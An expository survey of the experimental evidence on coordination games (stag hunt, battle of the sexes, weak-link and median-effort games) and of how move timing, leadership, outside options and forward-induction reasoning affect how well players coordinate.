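# Forward induction and the timing of moves in coordination games: the experimental evidence

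## What are coordination games, and how well do people coordinate when they move at the same time?

In a coordination game, people do well if their choices fit together, and there is more than one way for them to fit. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right. Two firms can both adopt one technical standard or both adopt the other. People can fail to coordinate even when they want the same thing, because each has to choose without knowing what the others will do.

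Since the late 1980s, economists have studied these games in the laboratory, usually with students who earn real money according to how they play. They have varied the timing, meaning who moves first, who sees what, and whether anything happens before the game itself. An early move might help people coordinate because others can predict what a player will do next from what that player has already chosen and given up. Game theorists call this inference forward induction. Researchers still disagree about how far changes in timing help people coordinate, and about whether forward induction is the reason when they do. The baseline for judging any improvement is how well people coordinate when everyone moves at once.

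### The stag hunt

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A coordination game has several Nash equilibria. The definition does not determine which one the players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all on the first try.

The simplest example takes its name from a story that Rousseau published in 1755. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, sets it out in modern terms: a stag hunt succeeds only if every hunter takes part, while a hunter can catch rabbits alone. With two players and small numbers the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first in each cell):

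| | Column: risky | Column: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: risky** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: safe** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both players taking the risky action is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get 3 instead of 4. Both taking the safe action is also an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of 3. The first is called the payoff-dominant, or efficient, equilibrium because it gives both players more.

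A player may still play safe because they doubt that the partner will take the risk. Suppose the player thinks the partner will take the risky action with probability *p*. The risky action then pays 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, or 4*p* on average, while the safe action always pays 3. The risky action is better only if 4*p* is more than 3, so the player has to be more than 75% confident that the partner will take it too. The partner faces the same choice and knows that the first player does, so each needs to be fairly sure that the other is confident enough to take the risk. Economists call this doubt strategic uncertainty, and it remains even when everyone knows the rules and payoffs.

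John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, in their 1988 theory of how players settle on one equilibrium among several, proposed risk dominance as a way to compare equilibria under this kind of doubt. If a player has no idea what the partner will do and treats the partner's two actions as equally likely, the risky action in the game above pays 2 on average and the safe action pays 3, so the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. Payoff dominance and risk dominance therefore favor different equilibria in this game. If the safe action paid 1 instead of 3, a player would need only 25% confidence that the partner would choose the risky action to choose it too, and the efficient equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

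Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross were the first to study these games experimentally, and they found that people often miss the efficient equilibrium. They published their results in 1990; the working paper is Ross, Cooper and colleagues (1987), *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games*. They used symmetric games in which both players move at once and one equilibrium is better for everybody than another. Sharma, Anamika and colleagues (2017), in *The Saga of KPR*, describe the design as two players with three strategies each. Changing the payoffs of the third strategy could change which equilibrium the players reached, which is surprising because that strategy was dominated, meaning a player could always do better by choosing something else. Ross and colleagues suggest that players initially see some chance of meeting a cooperative partner who will use the dominated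 strategy anyway. That would be enough to change the best reply, and a small shift in early choices can then lead a group to a different equilibrium.

The same four economists ran the first experiment on the two-action stag hunt in 1992, and most of their players chose the safe action. For a while this made risk dominance look like the rule. The later record is messier. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, put together the raw data from eight stag-hunt experiments, with 970 players and 18 sets of payoffs. Nobody could talk before playing, and nobody kept the same partner throughout. In some of these games the safe action pays a fixed amount, as in the table above. Those games differ, after rescaling, only in how confident a player must be before the risky action is worth taking:

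| Confidence needed | Players | Risky choices, period 1 | Risky choices, period 8 | Lowest and highest session, period 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% (one session) |
| 50% | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70% to 100% |
| 69% | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36% to 69% |
| 75% | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0% to 100% |
| 80% | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0% to 50% |

In the 4, 3, 0 game (the 75% row), more than half of the players took the risky action, although the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant. But by the eighth period, nobody was choosing the risky action in at least one session, and everybody was choosing it in at least one other. Because a single session could have suggested either result, it makes sense to test a change in timing over several sessions and compare it with simultaneous play in the same laboratory with the same payoffs.

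The pooled experiments also differ in ways other than payoffs. Dal Bó and colleagues found that, among games with the 80% threshold, players chose the risky action more often when they could expect more meetings with the same partner. So they ran a new experiment in which 70 Brown University students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 periods, never meeting the same partner twice. Players always earned 90 each if both chose the risky action and 60 each if both chose the safe one, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied. In the last period, 97% took the risky action in the game where 24% confidence that the partner would also take it was enough to justify it, and 9% did so in the game that required 91%. Across all the games, the share of risky choices fell from 61% in the first period to 51% in the last.

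This design still leaves a lot unexplained. In one of the games where the efficient equilibrium was risk-dominant, the share of risky choices rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. When new groups played one of the 16 games at a time, they took the risky action more often than the students who had all 16 in front of them. In one such game they chose it more and more often, although the safe action was risk-dominant. Dal Bó and colleagues tested whether mental load was the reason by using a more complex game, but the added complexity made little difference.

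The payoff gap between the good and the bad equilibrium also seems to affect baseline coordination. In *Coordination in stag hunt games*, Silva (2024) pooled ten experiments covering 33 games and compared two that are equally risky by the usual measures, with a player needing about 54% confidence to justify the risky action in each. In one game, 64% of players took the risky action in the first round and 50% in round 75. In the other, 81% took it in the first round and 88% in round 75. Silva attributes the difference to the larger payoff gap in the second game.

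### The battle of the sexes

In a stag hunt the players agree on which equilibrium is best. In the battle of the sexes they do not. Call the two equilibria X and Y. Row prefers X, Column prefers Y, and both would rather meet at either than miss each other:

| | Column: X | Column: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: X** | 600, 200 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Y** | 0, 0 | 200, 600 |

Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects between the two equilibria, because neither equilibrium is better for both players and the game looks the same from both sides. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises and chooses their own favourite three times in four. To see why this is an equilibrium, consider Row's choice. If Column picks Y with probability 3/4, then X pays Row 600 a quarter of the time and Y pays Row 200 three quarters of the time. Both average 150, so Row has no reason to prefer either.

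Players do poorly in this third equilibrium. They match only when exactly one of them gives way, which happens 37.5% of the time (2 × 3/4 × 1/4). If each player tossed a fair coin instead, they would match half the time and earn an average of 200 each. A pair that always met at X, or always at Y, would earn a total of 800.

Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1989) had people play this game simultaneously for payoffs of 600 and 200. The players matched less than 42% of the time, which is less often than if they had tossed coins and not far from the rate in the randomising equilibrium. When the same team ran the game again for a 1993 article, players chose their own favourite a little over 60% of the time, according to Camerer (1997), *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*.

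So players in a simultaneous battle of the sexes could coordinate much more often than they do. They need a reason, visible to both, for one of them to give way, and having one player move first might provide it.

### Effort games in groups

Two players can fail to coordinate because one is unsure what the other will do. This uncertainty is greater in a larger group, and how quickly it grows with group size depends on how individual choices determine payoffs.

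In a minimum-effort game, or weak-link game, each member of a group picks an effort level and the lowest choice holds everyone back. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) used efforts from 1 to 7 and this formula, in dollars per round:

payoff = 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort) + 0.60

Three of the seven effort levels are enough to show the pattern in the payoffs, which Crawford reproduces in full:

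| | Lowest effort in group: 7 | Lowest effort in group: 4 | Lowest effort in group: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own effort: 7** | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| **Own effort: 4** | | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **Own effort: 1** | | | 0.70 |

Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, so the full game has seven equilibria, and all players agree that the one at effort 7 is best and the one at effort 1 is worst. Raising effort by one step always costs 10 cents but returns 20 cents only if everybody else's effort is at least that high, so the step is worth taking when the chance of that is above one half. With a single partner, a player needs to be more than 50% confident that the partner will choose at least that effort. With 14 others who choose independently, the player needs to be about 95% confident in each of them.

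Groups of 14 to 16 students played for ten rounds and learned the group's lowest effort after each one. Their first choices were spread across the range, but Crawford reports that 72% of the players reached the lowest level within ten rounds.

To check whether the players had understood the game, the experimenters set the cost of effort to zero, so that effort 7 could never do worse than any other choice and sometimes did better. In the first round 84% chose it, and by the fifth 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, effort collapsed again, with 84% choosing the lowest level within five rounds. The players evidently understood the incentives well enough but lacked confidence in the 13 or more other players.

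The experimenters then split the students into small groups, nearly all of them pairs, with the original payoffs. Of the students who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Effort showed no clear trend when students changed partners every round. Group size and the chance to build a history with one person both made a large difference.

Camerer notes that the spread of first-round choices does not depend on group size. Players seem to guess what one typical person would do and assume the whole group would do the same. Until the first announcement, they therefore overlook how likely it is that at least one member of a large group will choose low.

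The median-effort game is more forgiving. Here a player's payoff depends on the group's median choice and on the distance from it, so one cautious person cannot pull everybody down. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991), in *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, mostly used groups of nine. In their main version, with choices from 1 to 7 again, the formula was:

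payoff = 0.10 × (median) − 0.05 × (median − own choice)² + 0.60

If all players choose 7, they earn 1.30 each, and if all choose 1, they earn 0.70 each. A player who chooses 7 when the median is 1 loses 1.10. The most cautious choice is 3, which guarantees at least 0.50 whatever the others do. Players who followed payoff dominance would therefore choose 7, while players who each guarded against the worst case would choose 3.

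First-round medians varied between groups. With three minor exceptions, every group converged completely, within five or ten rounds, on the equilibrium that matched its own first-round median. Van Huyck and colleagues attributed this to the "historical accident" of the first round.

Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, doubted that accident alone explains why groups repeat their earlier median. Cautious people may produce a low median in round one and again in round two because they are cautious. To separate the two explanations, he used a two-action stag hunt in which the safe action always paid 3, while the risky action paid 5 or 1 depending on the median choice. Groups of seven people played two rounds to set a precedent, and then smaller groups of three drawn from the same seven played a third. All 12 smaller groups repeated the earlier median.

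In other sessions, four computer players outvoted three humans for two rounds and then dropped out. The computers' choice was set at random. All nine groups with a good start stayed at the efficient equilibrium, and seven of the ten groups with a bad start escaped it. The starting point therefore mattered, but much less than the results from the human groups alone would suggest. The samples are small, and the difference is significant only at the 10% level. A precedent set by computers is also perhaps weak, since players learn nothing from it about the other humans. Still, in any experiment where players sort themselves by their own earlier choices, an apparent effect of the earlier stage may partly reflect differences between the players who made different choices.

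### Putting moves in order

A payoff table doesn't show the order in which players move. To show that order, theorists draw a game tree, which starts from a single point, branches at each move into the available actions, and ends in payoffs. The points where a player has to move are called nodes.

In a game tree, an information set is a collection of nodes that the player about to move cannot tell apart. A tree for the battle of the sexes can show Row's move first and Column's second. If Column sees what Row did, Column's two nodes are separate information sets, and Column can plan a different reply at each. If Column does not see it, both nodes belong to one information set, and Column has to choose a single action for both.

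A subgame is a part of the game tree that could be a game on its own. It starts at a single node that the player moving there can identify, includes everything that follows, and does not split any information set. Backward induction solves a game by finding what a rational player would do in the last subgames, regardless of earlier moves, and then working back to the start. In a battle of the sexes where Row moves first and Column sees the move, Column does best to match Row's choice, since 200 is better than nothing. Row can foresee this, so Row picks X and collects 600.

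People do not always reason backward from the end of a game. Camerer describes a bargaining experiment with up to three rounds of offers, in which the sum to divide shrank after each rejection. Each round's sum was hidden in a box on a computer screen until the player opened it. Backward induction starts from the last box, but players tended to look at the first one first and longest. They never opened the second box in 19% of trials, or the third in 10%. Players who had received brief training in backward induction did find the predicted offers.

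An experimenter can change the timing of a coordination game in several ways. The most direct is to let one player move first and show that move to the other, which splits the second player's information set. The experimenter can also keep the game simultaneous but add a stage before it, in which players might be able to take a sure payoff and leave, pay to enter, publicly give up money, or send a costly message. Before each stag hunt in *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (Gill, Prowse and Reddinger, 2025), for example, each of two partners decides whether to invest in the team, and both decisions are revealed. A third option is to let the players choose the order, so that anyone can act now or wait and see what others do.

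The last way is for the experimenter to tell both players that one of them moves first but hide the move from the other. It seems this should have no effect, because the second player's information set and the rest of the game tree are the same as in the simultaneous game. Camerer recounts that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who laid the foundations of game theory in 1944, believed that information mattered and timing by itself did not. On their view, a player who cannot see an earlier move has no reason to care whether it has already happened.

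## Does it help if the second player sees the first player's move?

In theory, players in a stag hunt reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium if the second player sees the first player's move. In the 4, 3, 0 game, backward induction starts with the second player, the follower, who does best by matching the first player, the leader. After the risky action, the follower gets 4 by matching it and 3 by playing safe. After the safe action, the follower gets 3 by playing safe and 0 by taking the risk. The leader can therefore expect 4 from the risky action and 3 from the safe one, and so takes the risk. This holds however low the payoff to a lone risk-taker is, even if it were a loss of 100 instead of 0.

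A follower could still plan to play safe whatever the leader does, and the leader's best reply to that plan would be to play safe too. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the follower's plan would mean giving up 1 for no reason if the leader took the risk. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no player's plan includes such a choice. The sequential stag hunt has only one subgame-perfect outcome, the efficient one.

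In the battle of the sexes, the follower matches the leader's move to get 200 rather than nothing, so the leader gets their preferred equilibrium. Even the follower earns more this way than players did in Cooper and colleagues' simultaneous version, where pairs matched so rarely that players averaged under 168 each.

Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner made this argument in a 1985 article about technical standards. In their model, firms decide one after another whether to leave an old standard for a new one, and each sees what the earlier firms did. Suppose every firm prefers everyone using the new standard to everyone using the old one, and all the firms know this. The last firm will then switch if the others have. Knowing this, the firm before it will also switch if the earlier firms have. The same reasoning applies back to the first firm, which can safely switch because it expects the rest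 to follow.

Followers who see the leader's only choice don't need forward induction, because they can pick the larger of two known payoffs, whatever the leader's motive and even if the leader chose by mistake. Better coordination when the move itself is visible is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people reason by forward induction. In the experiment by Gill and colleagues, by contrast, partners saw each other's investments but then played the stag hunt simultaneously. An investment raised the payoff from coordinating, but it could also indicate what the investor would do next, and the researchers found evidence that it did.

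### The risk of going first

The leader still has to trust the follower. In the 4, 3, 0 game, the leader should take the risk only if more than 75% confident that the follower will match it, the same threshold as in the simultaneous game. But when the follower can see the leader's move, the leader only has to believe that the follower will prefer 4 to 3. In the simultaneous game, even a sensible partner might play safe because they doubt the leader.

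It is hard to measure how much seeing the first player's move helps pairs, partly because some pairs coordinate so well without it that they have little room to improve. Kaplan, Ruffle and Shtudiner (2018), in *Cooperation through Coordination in Two Stages*, cite a 1989 experiment by Harrison and Hirshleifer in which two-player groups reached the highest efforts in a minimum-effort game whether they moved in sequence or simultaneously. Van Huyck and colleagues also saw high efforts in fixed pairs.

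*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) tested a version of Farrell and Saloner's model that gives leaders more reason to hesitate. Each of two players privately learned a number between 0 and 10, which set how much a new platform was worth to them. They could switch at once, with no way back, or wait and see what the other did. If both stayed on the old platform, they got 7 each, and if both switched, each got their own number plus 2. A player left behind on the old platform got 5, so anyone with a number above 3 would want to follow a switch. A player who switched alone got their number, or half of it in a second version.

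In equilibrium, players switch first only if their number is above 6, or above 7.3 in the second version. If both players drew 5.5, each would like them both to switch, but neither would switch first. In the laboratory, players usually followed when they saw the other switch. However, they often didn't switch first when the theory predicted they would, apparently because switching alone would leave them worse off.

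Followers may be less dependable when they have their own information about whether the joint action is worthwhile. Heggedal and colleagues contrast their result with a 2014 experiment by Brindisi and colleagues, which had the same order of moves but gave each player a private signal about conditions that affected both. In that experiment, the wish to match the other player did not strongly determine people's choices. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (2023), a theoretical paper, concludes that a leader may choose inefficiently unless they know sufficiently more than the followers, even though everyone has the same goal.

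### Seeing what a partner did last time

People often can't see what someone is doing now but do know how that person behaved before. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich 2000, published in a journal in 2002) reports an experiment comparing knowledge of a partner's past behavior with cheap talk, meaning free messages that don't bind the sender. Groups of 20 students, mostly University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, played ten rounds of a stag hunt, with a new partner each time. In one version, one member of each pair saw what the other had done in the previous round with somebody else. In another, one member told the other which action they intended to take. Either way, both players then chose simultaneously.

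The risky action paid 70 if both players took it and 10 if only one did. The safe action always paid 55, so a player again needed 75% confidence that the other would take the risky action to choose it too. Efficiency in the table is the pair's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Information before choosing | Risky choices | Pairs that matched | Efficiency |
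|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | 45% |
| Partner's previous action | 76% | 67% | 64% |
| Partner's message | 84% | 84% | 80% |

If everyone had always played safe, efficiency would have been 60%. The students with no information did worse than that, because so many took the risk alone, and those who saw past actions did only slightly better. There were three sessions of each version. Messages produced statistically significant gains in matching and efficiency, but the gains from seeing past actions were not significant.

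Messages predicted a partner's move better than past actions did because they were about the current round. Messages matched the sender's subsequent action 89% of the time, compared with 80% for previous actions. Players took the risky action 98% of the time after receiving a message announcing it, and 83% of the time after seeing that their partner had taken it in the previous round. A follower who sees the current move doesn't have to guess it, so the results for past actions probably understate how much seeing the current move could help.

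Duffy and Feltovich also used the game of chicken, in which each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way. Seeing past actions did not help players coordinate in this game, as exactly one gave way in 44% of pairs, compared with 48% with no information. Payoffs still rose, because players gave way more often and did fairly well when both gave way.

*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to think an imperfect view of the other player's current move could be enough to produce the payoff-dominant outcome. In its model, players prepare their actions in advance, see noisy signals of each other's preparations, and can change their plans. If players occasionally make small mistakes, the probability of the payoff-dominant outcome approaches one as watching becomes cheaper and more precise, even when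 the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant.

### One leader and several followers

Backward induction also works in a larger group if everyone moves in turn and sees all the earlier moves. In the minimum-effort game of Van Huyck and colleagues, the last player does best to match the lowest effort so far. The second-to-last player can rely on this and does the same. The same reasoning applies to each earlier player, so the first player chooses 7, the highest effort.

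The solution no longer holds if only one person leads and the rest then choose simultaneously. After a leader picks 7, the followers still play a minimum-effort game with each other that has seven equilibria. A high first move may make one of them a focal point, but it can't rule out the others. A low first move does rule out the equilibria above it, since nobody gains from exceeding it.

Most experiments on visible leaders use this arrangement. In *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) had 108 participants at the University of Kent play in fixed groups for ten rounds at a time, using the payoffs from Van Huyck and colleagues. In some groups of four, the computer picked a leader at random each round. In others, whoever chose first became the leader. The comparison groups had three or four members, who all chose at once. After each round, players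 learned only their group's lowest choice.

The groups of three serve as a comparison because a follower in a group of four who has seen the leader's choice is unsure about only two other players. If the others choose independently, a player in a simultaneous group of four needs to be about 79% sure of each of the other three for an extra step of effort to be worthwhile. A follower who has seen the leader choose high needs to be about 71% sure of each of the other two, while the leader's threshold is still 79%. If a leader only removes one source of doubt, followers should behave like members of a group of three.

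Average payoffs per round, out of a possible 1.30, were as follows:

| Group | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, simultaneous | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Four players, random leader | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Three players, simultaneous | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

By the tenth round, groups with leaders had closed roughly a quarter of the gap between the simultaneous groups of four and the maximum. This modest gain only brought them about level with the groups of three, which are a rough benchmark because they come from a single session of 12 people. In that round, followers averaged 0.85 with random leaders and 0.88 with volunteers, while the leaders averaged 0.79 and 0.80. Both leaders and followers did better than players without a leader, and the difference between leaders and followers was not statistically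 significant.

Followers did respond when the leader chose a high number. When the leader chose 7, followers chose 5.5 on average, against 4.2 in the groups of three. Some of this difference could be because leaders choose 7 in groups that are already doing well, but it was there in the first round too, at 5.2 against 4.3. Leaders also helped some failed groups recover. In 37 groups with leaders, the lowest choice was 1 at some point. Twelve of these groups later reached a minimum of 5 or more, each time after a leader had chosen 6 or 7. No group without a leader recovered in this way.

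Cartwright and colleagues attribute the limited gains mostly to the leaders, who chose 7 only about a third of the time. The leaders' caution was understandable, since choosing 1 guaranteed them 0.70, while randomly assigned leaders who chose 7 earned 0.64 on average. Volunteers who chose 7 earned 0.82 on average, but groups with volunteers did not do significantly better overall than groups with randomly assigned leaders. Cartwright and colleagues suspect that many people who believe in leading by example would still rather let someone else go first.

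Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017), in *Communication, leadership and coordination failure*, tested leaders whose choices the followers could see, in a game where leading is riskier. Groups of four students in Nottingham chose efforts of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, and each player earned 200 points, plus 6 times the group's lowest effort, minus 5 times their own. If everyone moves from 0 to 40, each player gains only 40 points, but a leader who chooses 40 loses the whole 200 if even one follower chooses 0. For 40 to be a better bet than 0, the leader has to be at least 83% sure that all three will follow, or about 94% sure of each.

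Some groups had a leader from the start, and others played ten rounds before getting one. Even among the groups that started with a leader, only about 30–40% kept their lowest effort above zero, and results were similar when the leader only suggested a number. In groups that had fallen to low effort, adding a leader raised average effort only briefly.

Followers had to say in advance how they would respond to each possible choice by the leader, so Dong and colleagues could work out whether bolder leaders would have earned more. They would not have, because a sizable minority of followers chose zero whatever the leader did, and one such follower in a group makes zero the best choice for everyone else.

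Large groups can sometimes coordinate well, though. Cartwright and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch in which the member with the best test score led a group of ten in every round. Efficiency improved immediately. It then stayed high if players could see the lowest choice in earlier rounds, but declined if they could not.

### When the follower would rather not fit in

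The argument from backward induction depends on the follower wanting to match. Kaplan and colleagues studied a game in which the follower's immediate interest conflicts with coordination. Two players each privately drew a value from 1 to 5, and each could enter or stay out. A player who entered alone earned their full value. If both entered, each earned a third of their own value. Staying out earned nothing. The pair earns most if only the player with the higher value enters, but in any single round each player earns more by entering than by staying out.

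The students kept the same partner for 60 rounds, which gave them a reason to cooperate, for example by taking turns or by staying out when they drew a low value. In 43 pairs, both players chose simultaneously. In 40 pairs, the same player always went first and the other saw that move before choosing. In 44 pairs, the players could decide in each round whether to act at once or wait.

The fixed order cut the share of rounds in which nobody entered from 8.7% to 0.6%. It did not reduce the larger problem of both players entering, which happened in 54% of rounds, compared with 52% under simultaneous choice. Second movers who had seen their partner enter still entered 82% of the time when their value was 3 and 96% of the time when it was 5. Average earnings per pair rose by about 4%, from 163 to 170, compared with an expected 216 under full cooperation. Pairs who could wait averaged 168, which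 was not significantly different from the average under simultaneous play.

Some pairs gained a lot from the fixed order, but 35% earned less than the average pair that moved simultaneously. In the pairs that earned least, second movers with a value of 1 still entered about three quarters of the time after their partner had entered, which Kaplan and colleagues interpret as retaliation against first movers who entered too often. Second movers in the pairs that earned most never did this. First movers whose choices best fitted the rule "enter only with a 4 or 5" earned 96 on average and their partners 89, while those who always entered earned 65 and their partners 60.

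## What is forward induction, and when should an earlier choice reveal a later one?

A follower who can see the leader's move only has to respond to it. But often both players choose at the same time, and one can see only something the other did beforehand. Forward induction means assuming that this earlier choice was rational and using it to predict the other player's next one.

The simplest case involves an outside option, a sure payoff that a player can take instead of playing the coordination game. Someone who turns it down presumably expects to get more by playing, which may be possible only if they play in a particular way. Theorists have applied the same idea to players who publicly burn money and to players who act early when they could have waited.

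### Turning down a sure payoff

Suppose Row can either take 2 or enter a battle of the sexes. Column sees whether Row entered, and if so, both choose X or Y simultaneously. If Row takes the 2, Column also gets 2, though the argument doesn't depend on Column's amount.

| | Column: X | Column: Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: take 2** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row: enter, then X** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: enter, then Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

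Backward induction does not settle what Row should do. If the players would meet at X after entry, Row should enter and collect 3. If they would meet at Y, Row would get only 1 and should take the 2. Both outcomes are subgame-perfect, because X and Y are both equilibria of the battle of the sexes. Forward induction leaves only one of them, in three steps:

1. Remove "enter, then Y" for Row. It pays at most 1, and Row could have had 2. This step requires only that Row is rational.
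2. Remove Y for Column. A Row who has entered will now play X, so X pays Column 1 and Y pays nothing. Column has to be rational, and has to believe that Row is rational even after seeing Row enter.
3. Remove "take 2" for Row. With Column playing X, entering pays 3. Row has to believe that Column is rational and that Column will draw the conclusion in step 2.

Row therefore enters, and both play X.

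The argument depends most on what Column believes after seeing Row enter. Column might begin by believing that Row is rational and that Row expects Column to play Y. Together these beliefs imply that Row will take the 2, so if Row enters, at least one of the beliefs is wrong. Forward induction requires Column to keep believing that Row is rational and to give up the other belief. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) show in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* that Row can stay out even if both players are rational, both are certain of this at the start, each is certain that the other is certain, and so on. This is possible because Column may stop believing that Row is rational when Row does something unexpected.

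The same three steps work in the 4, 3, 0 stag hunt if Row can take 3.5 instead of playing:

| | Column: risky | Column: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: take 3.5** | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| **Row: enter, then risky** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: enter, then safe** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

1. Remove "enter, then safe" for Row. It always pays 3, which is less than 3.5. Again, Row only has to be rational.
2. Remove the safe action for Column. If Column still believes that Row is rational after seeing Row enter, Column expects the risky action and gets 4 by matching it, compared with 3 by playing safe.
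3. Remove "take 3.5" for Row. If Row believes that Column is rational and will reason in this way, Row expects 4 from entering.

Row needs to be more than 87.5% sure that Column will take the risk to turn down the 3.5, instead of the usual 75%, so entering the game suggests that Row is unusually confident. Column still needs to be only 75% sure that Row will take the risk.

In the stag hunt, both players gain if Column accepts this reasoning. In the battle of the sexes, Column ends up with 1 but would have had 2 if Row had stayed out, so Column would like Row to believe that entering won't change Column's mind.

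### When entering reveals nothing

The first step works only if the option pays Row more than one of the equilibria does. Suppose it pays 0.5 in the battle of the sexes. "Enter, then Y" can now pay 1, so a rational Row might enter with either action in mind. In fact, every rational Row should enter, because Row can average 0.75 whatever Column does by choosing X a quarter of the time at random and Y otherwise. Column therefore learns nothing about Row's next action from seeing Row enter.

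In the stag hunt, an outside option of 2 is similarly useless, because Row can enter, play safe and be certain of 3. Column still needs to be 75% confident that Row will hunt stag, and Row's decision to enter gives Column no new reason to think so.

| Game | Option pays Row | When should Row enter? | What can Column infer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0.5 | Always | Nothing about X or Y |
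| Battle of the sexes | 2 | Only to play X | Row will play X |
| Stag hunt | 2 | Always | Nothing about risky or safe |
| Stag hunt | 3.5 | Only to take the risk | Row will take the risk |

An outside option is relevant if it pays Row more than Row would earn in one equilibrium but less than in another, and irrelevant if it pays less than Row would earn in any equilibrium. If the option pays more than Row could earn by entering, a rational Row never enters, so Column cannot explain an entry by assuming that Row is rational.

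### Formal versions

Game theorists agree about these two examples but have found it hard to agree on a general definition. Gul and Pearce (1992) remarked in *Forward Induction and Public Randomization* that there was no consensus on what the term should mean. Some definitions use only the assumption that players are rational and reason about each other's rationality. Others depend on whether a proposed equilibrium would survive if a player departed from it.

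Iterated weak dominance, which belongs to the first group, repeatedly removes strategies that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. The three steps above are an example. In the second step, Y is only weakly worse than X for Column because both give Column the same payoff if Row takes the option.

The order of removal can matter, however. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, discuss this game:

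| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: top** | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row: middle** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Top is always best for Row. Removing bottom first makes left the better choice for Column, and Row gets 3. Removing middle first makes right better, and Row gets 2. Theorists can avoid the ambiguity by fixing the order, for example by removing every weakly dominated strategy at once in each round. But Hillas and Kohlberg object that using any fixed order means assuming that players consider a strategy removed later infinitely more likely than one removed earlier. The two outside-option games avoid this problem because each step has only one strategy to remove.

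Strong rationalizability, also called extensive-form rationalizability, follows players' beliefs through the game tree. David Pearce introduced it in 1984. It first keeps every strategy that is a best reply to some beliefs at each point where the strategy might require the player to move. In the next round, players must believe that the others are using the remaining strategies, as long as this fits what they have seen. The rounds continue until no more strategies drop out.

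Battigalli and Siniscalchi explain the procedure using strong belief. A player strongly believes something if they are certain of it at the start and remain certain until the evidence contradicts it. If an opponent's move rules out the most sophisticated reasoning, the player switches to the next most sophisticated explanation that fits. Battigalli and Siniscalchi want to make the assumptions behind this notion of forward induction explicit, so that others can judge whether they are plausible in a given situation. They do not claim that it is the right notion.

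*Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) reports that iterated weak dominance and strong rationalizability remove the same strategies in each round of reasoning in battle-of-the-sexes games with an outside option. The two methods can leave different strategies in other games.

Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, who introduced the term "forward induction", took the equilibrium-based approach in 1986. They looked for stable sets of equilibria. A set is stable if, when players have any small chance of making mistakes, the resulting game still has an equilibrium close to the set. They proved that if a strategy is not a best reply to any equilibrium in a stable set, that set contains a set that is stable in the game without that strategy.

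In the battle of the sexes, suppose Row always takes the 2. "Enter, then Y" is not a best reply in any equilibrium with this outcome, so the outcome should survive when that strategy is removed. But after the removal, Column should respond to entry with X, and Row should therefore enter, so the outcome does not survive.

This approach can rule out more strategies than rationality alone. Suppose that instead of taking a sure 3.5, Row could play some other game with Column that pays 3.5 if they match and nothing if they don't. If Row expected a mismatch there, Row might enter the stag hunt and play safe for 3. That strategy is no longer irrational, but it is worse than the 3.5 Row would get in an equilibrium of the other game. Someone who takes that equilibrium as the starting point can therefore infer more from Row's entry than someone who assumes only that Row is rational. The distinction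 matters in the experiment that Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) report in *Pre-play communication with forgone costly messages*, a stag hunt with optional messages in which only the equilibrium-based versions make a prediction.

Govindan and Wilson (2009), in *On Forward Induction*, define forward induction in terms of beliefs. They call a strategy relevant for a given outcome if it is a best reply in at least one equilibrium that produces that outcome. Forward induction requires players who see an unexpected move to believe, where possible, that it came from a relevant strategy.

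Suppose again that the outcome is Row taking 2. "Enter, then X" is relevant, because it also pays 2 on average if Column would play X two thirds of the time. "Enter, then Y" never pays more than 1, so it is not relevant. Column must therefore expect X after entry, which again gives Row a reason to enter. Zheng (2017), in *Strong Forward Induction*, points out that in some games this definition allows players to consider a dominated strategy more likely than the strategy that dominates it, and proposes a stronger version that rules this out.

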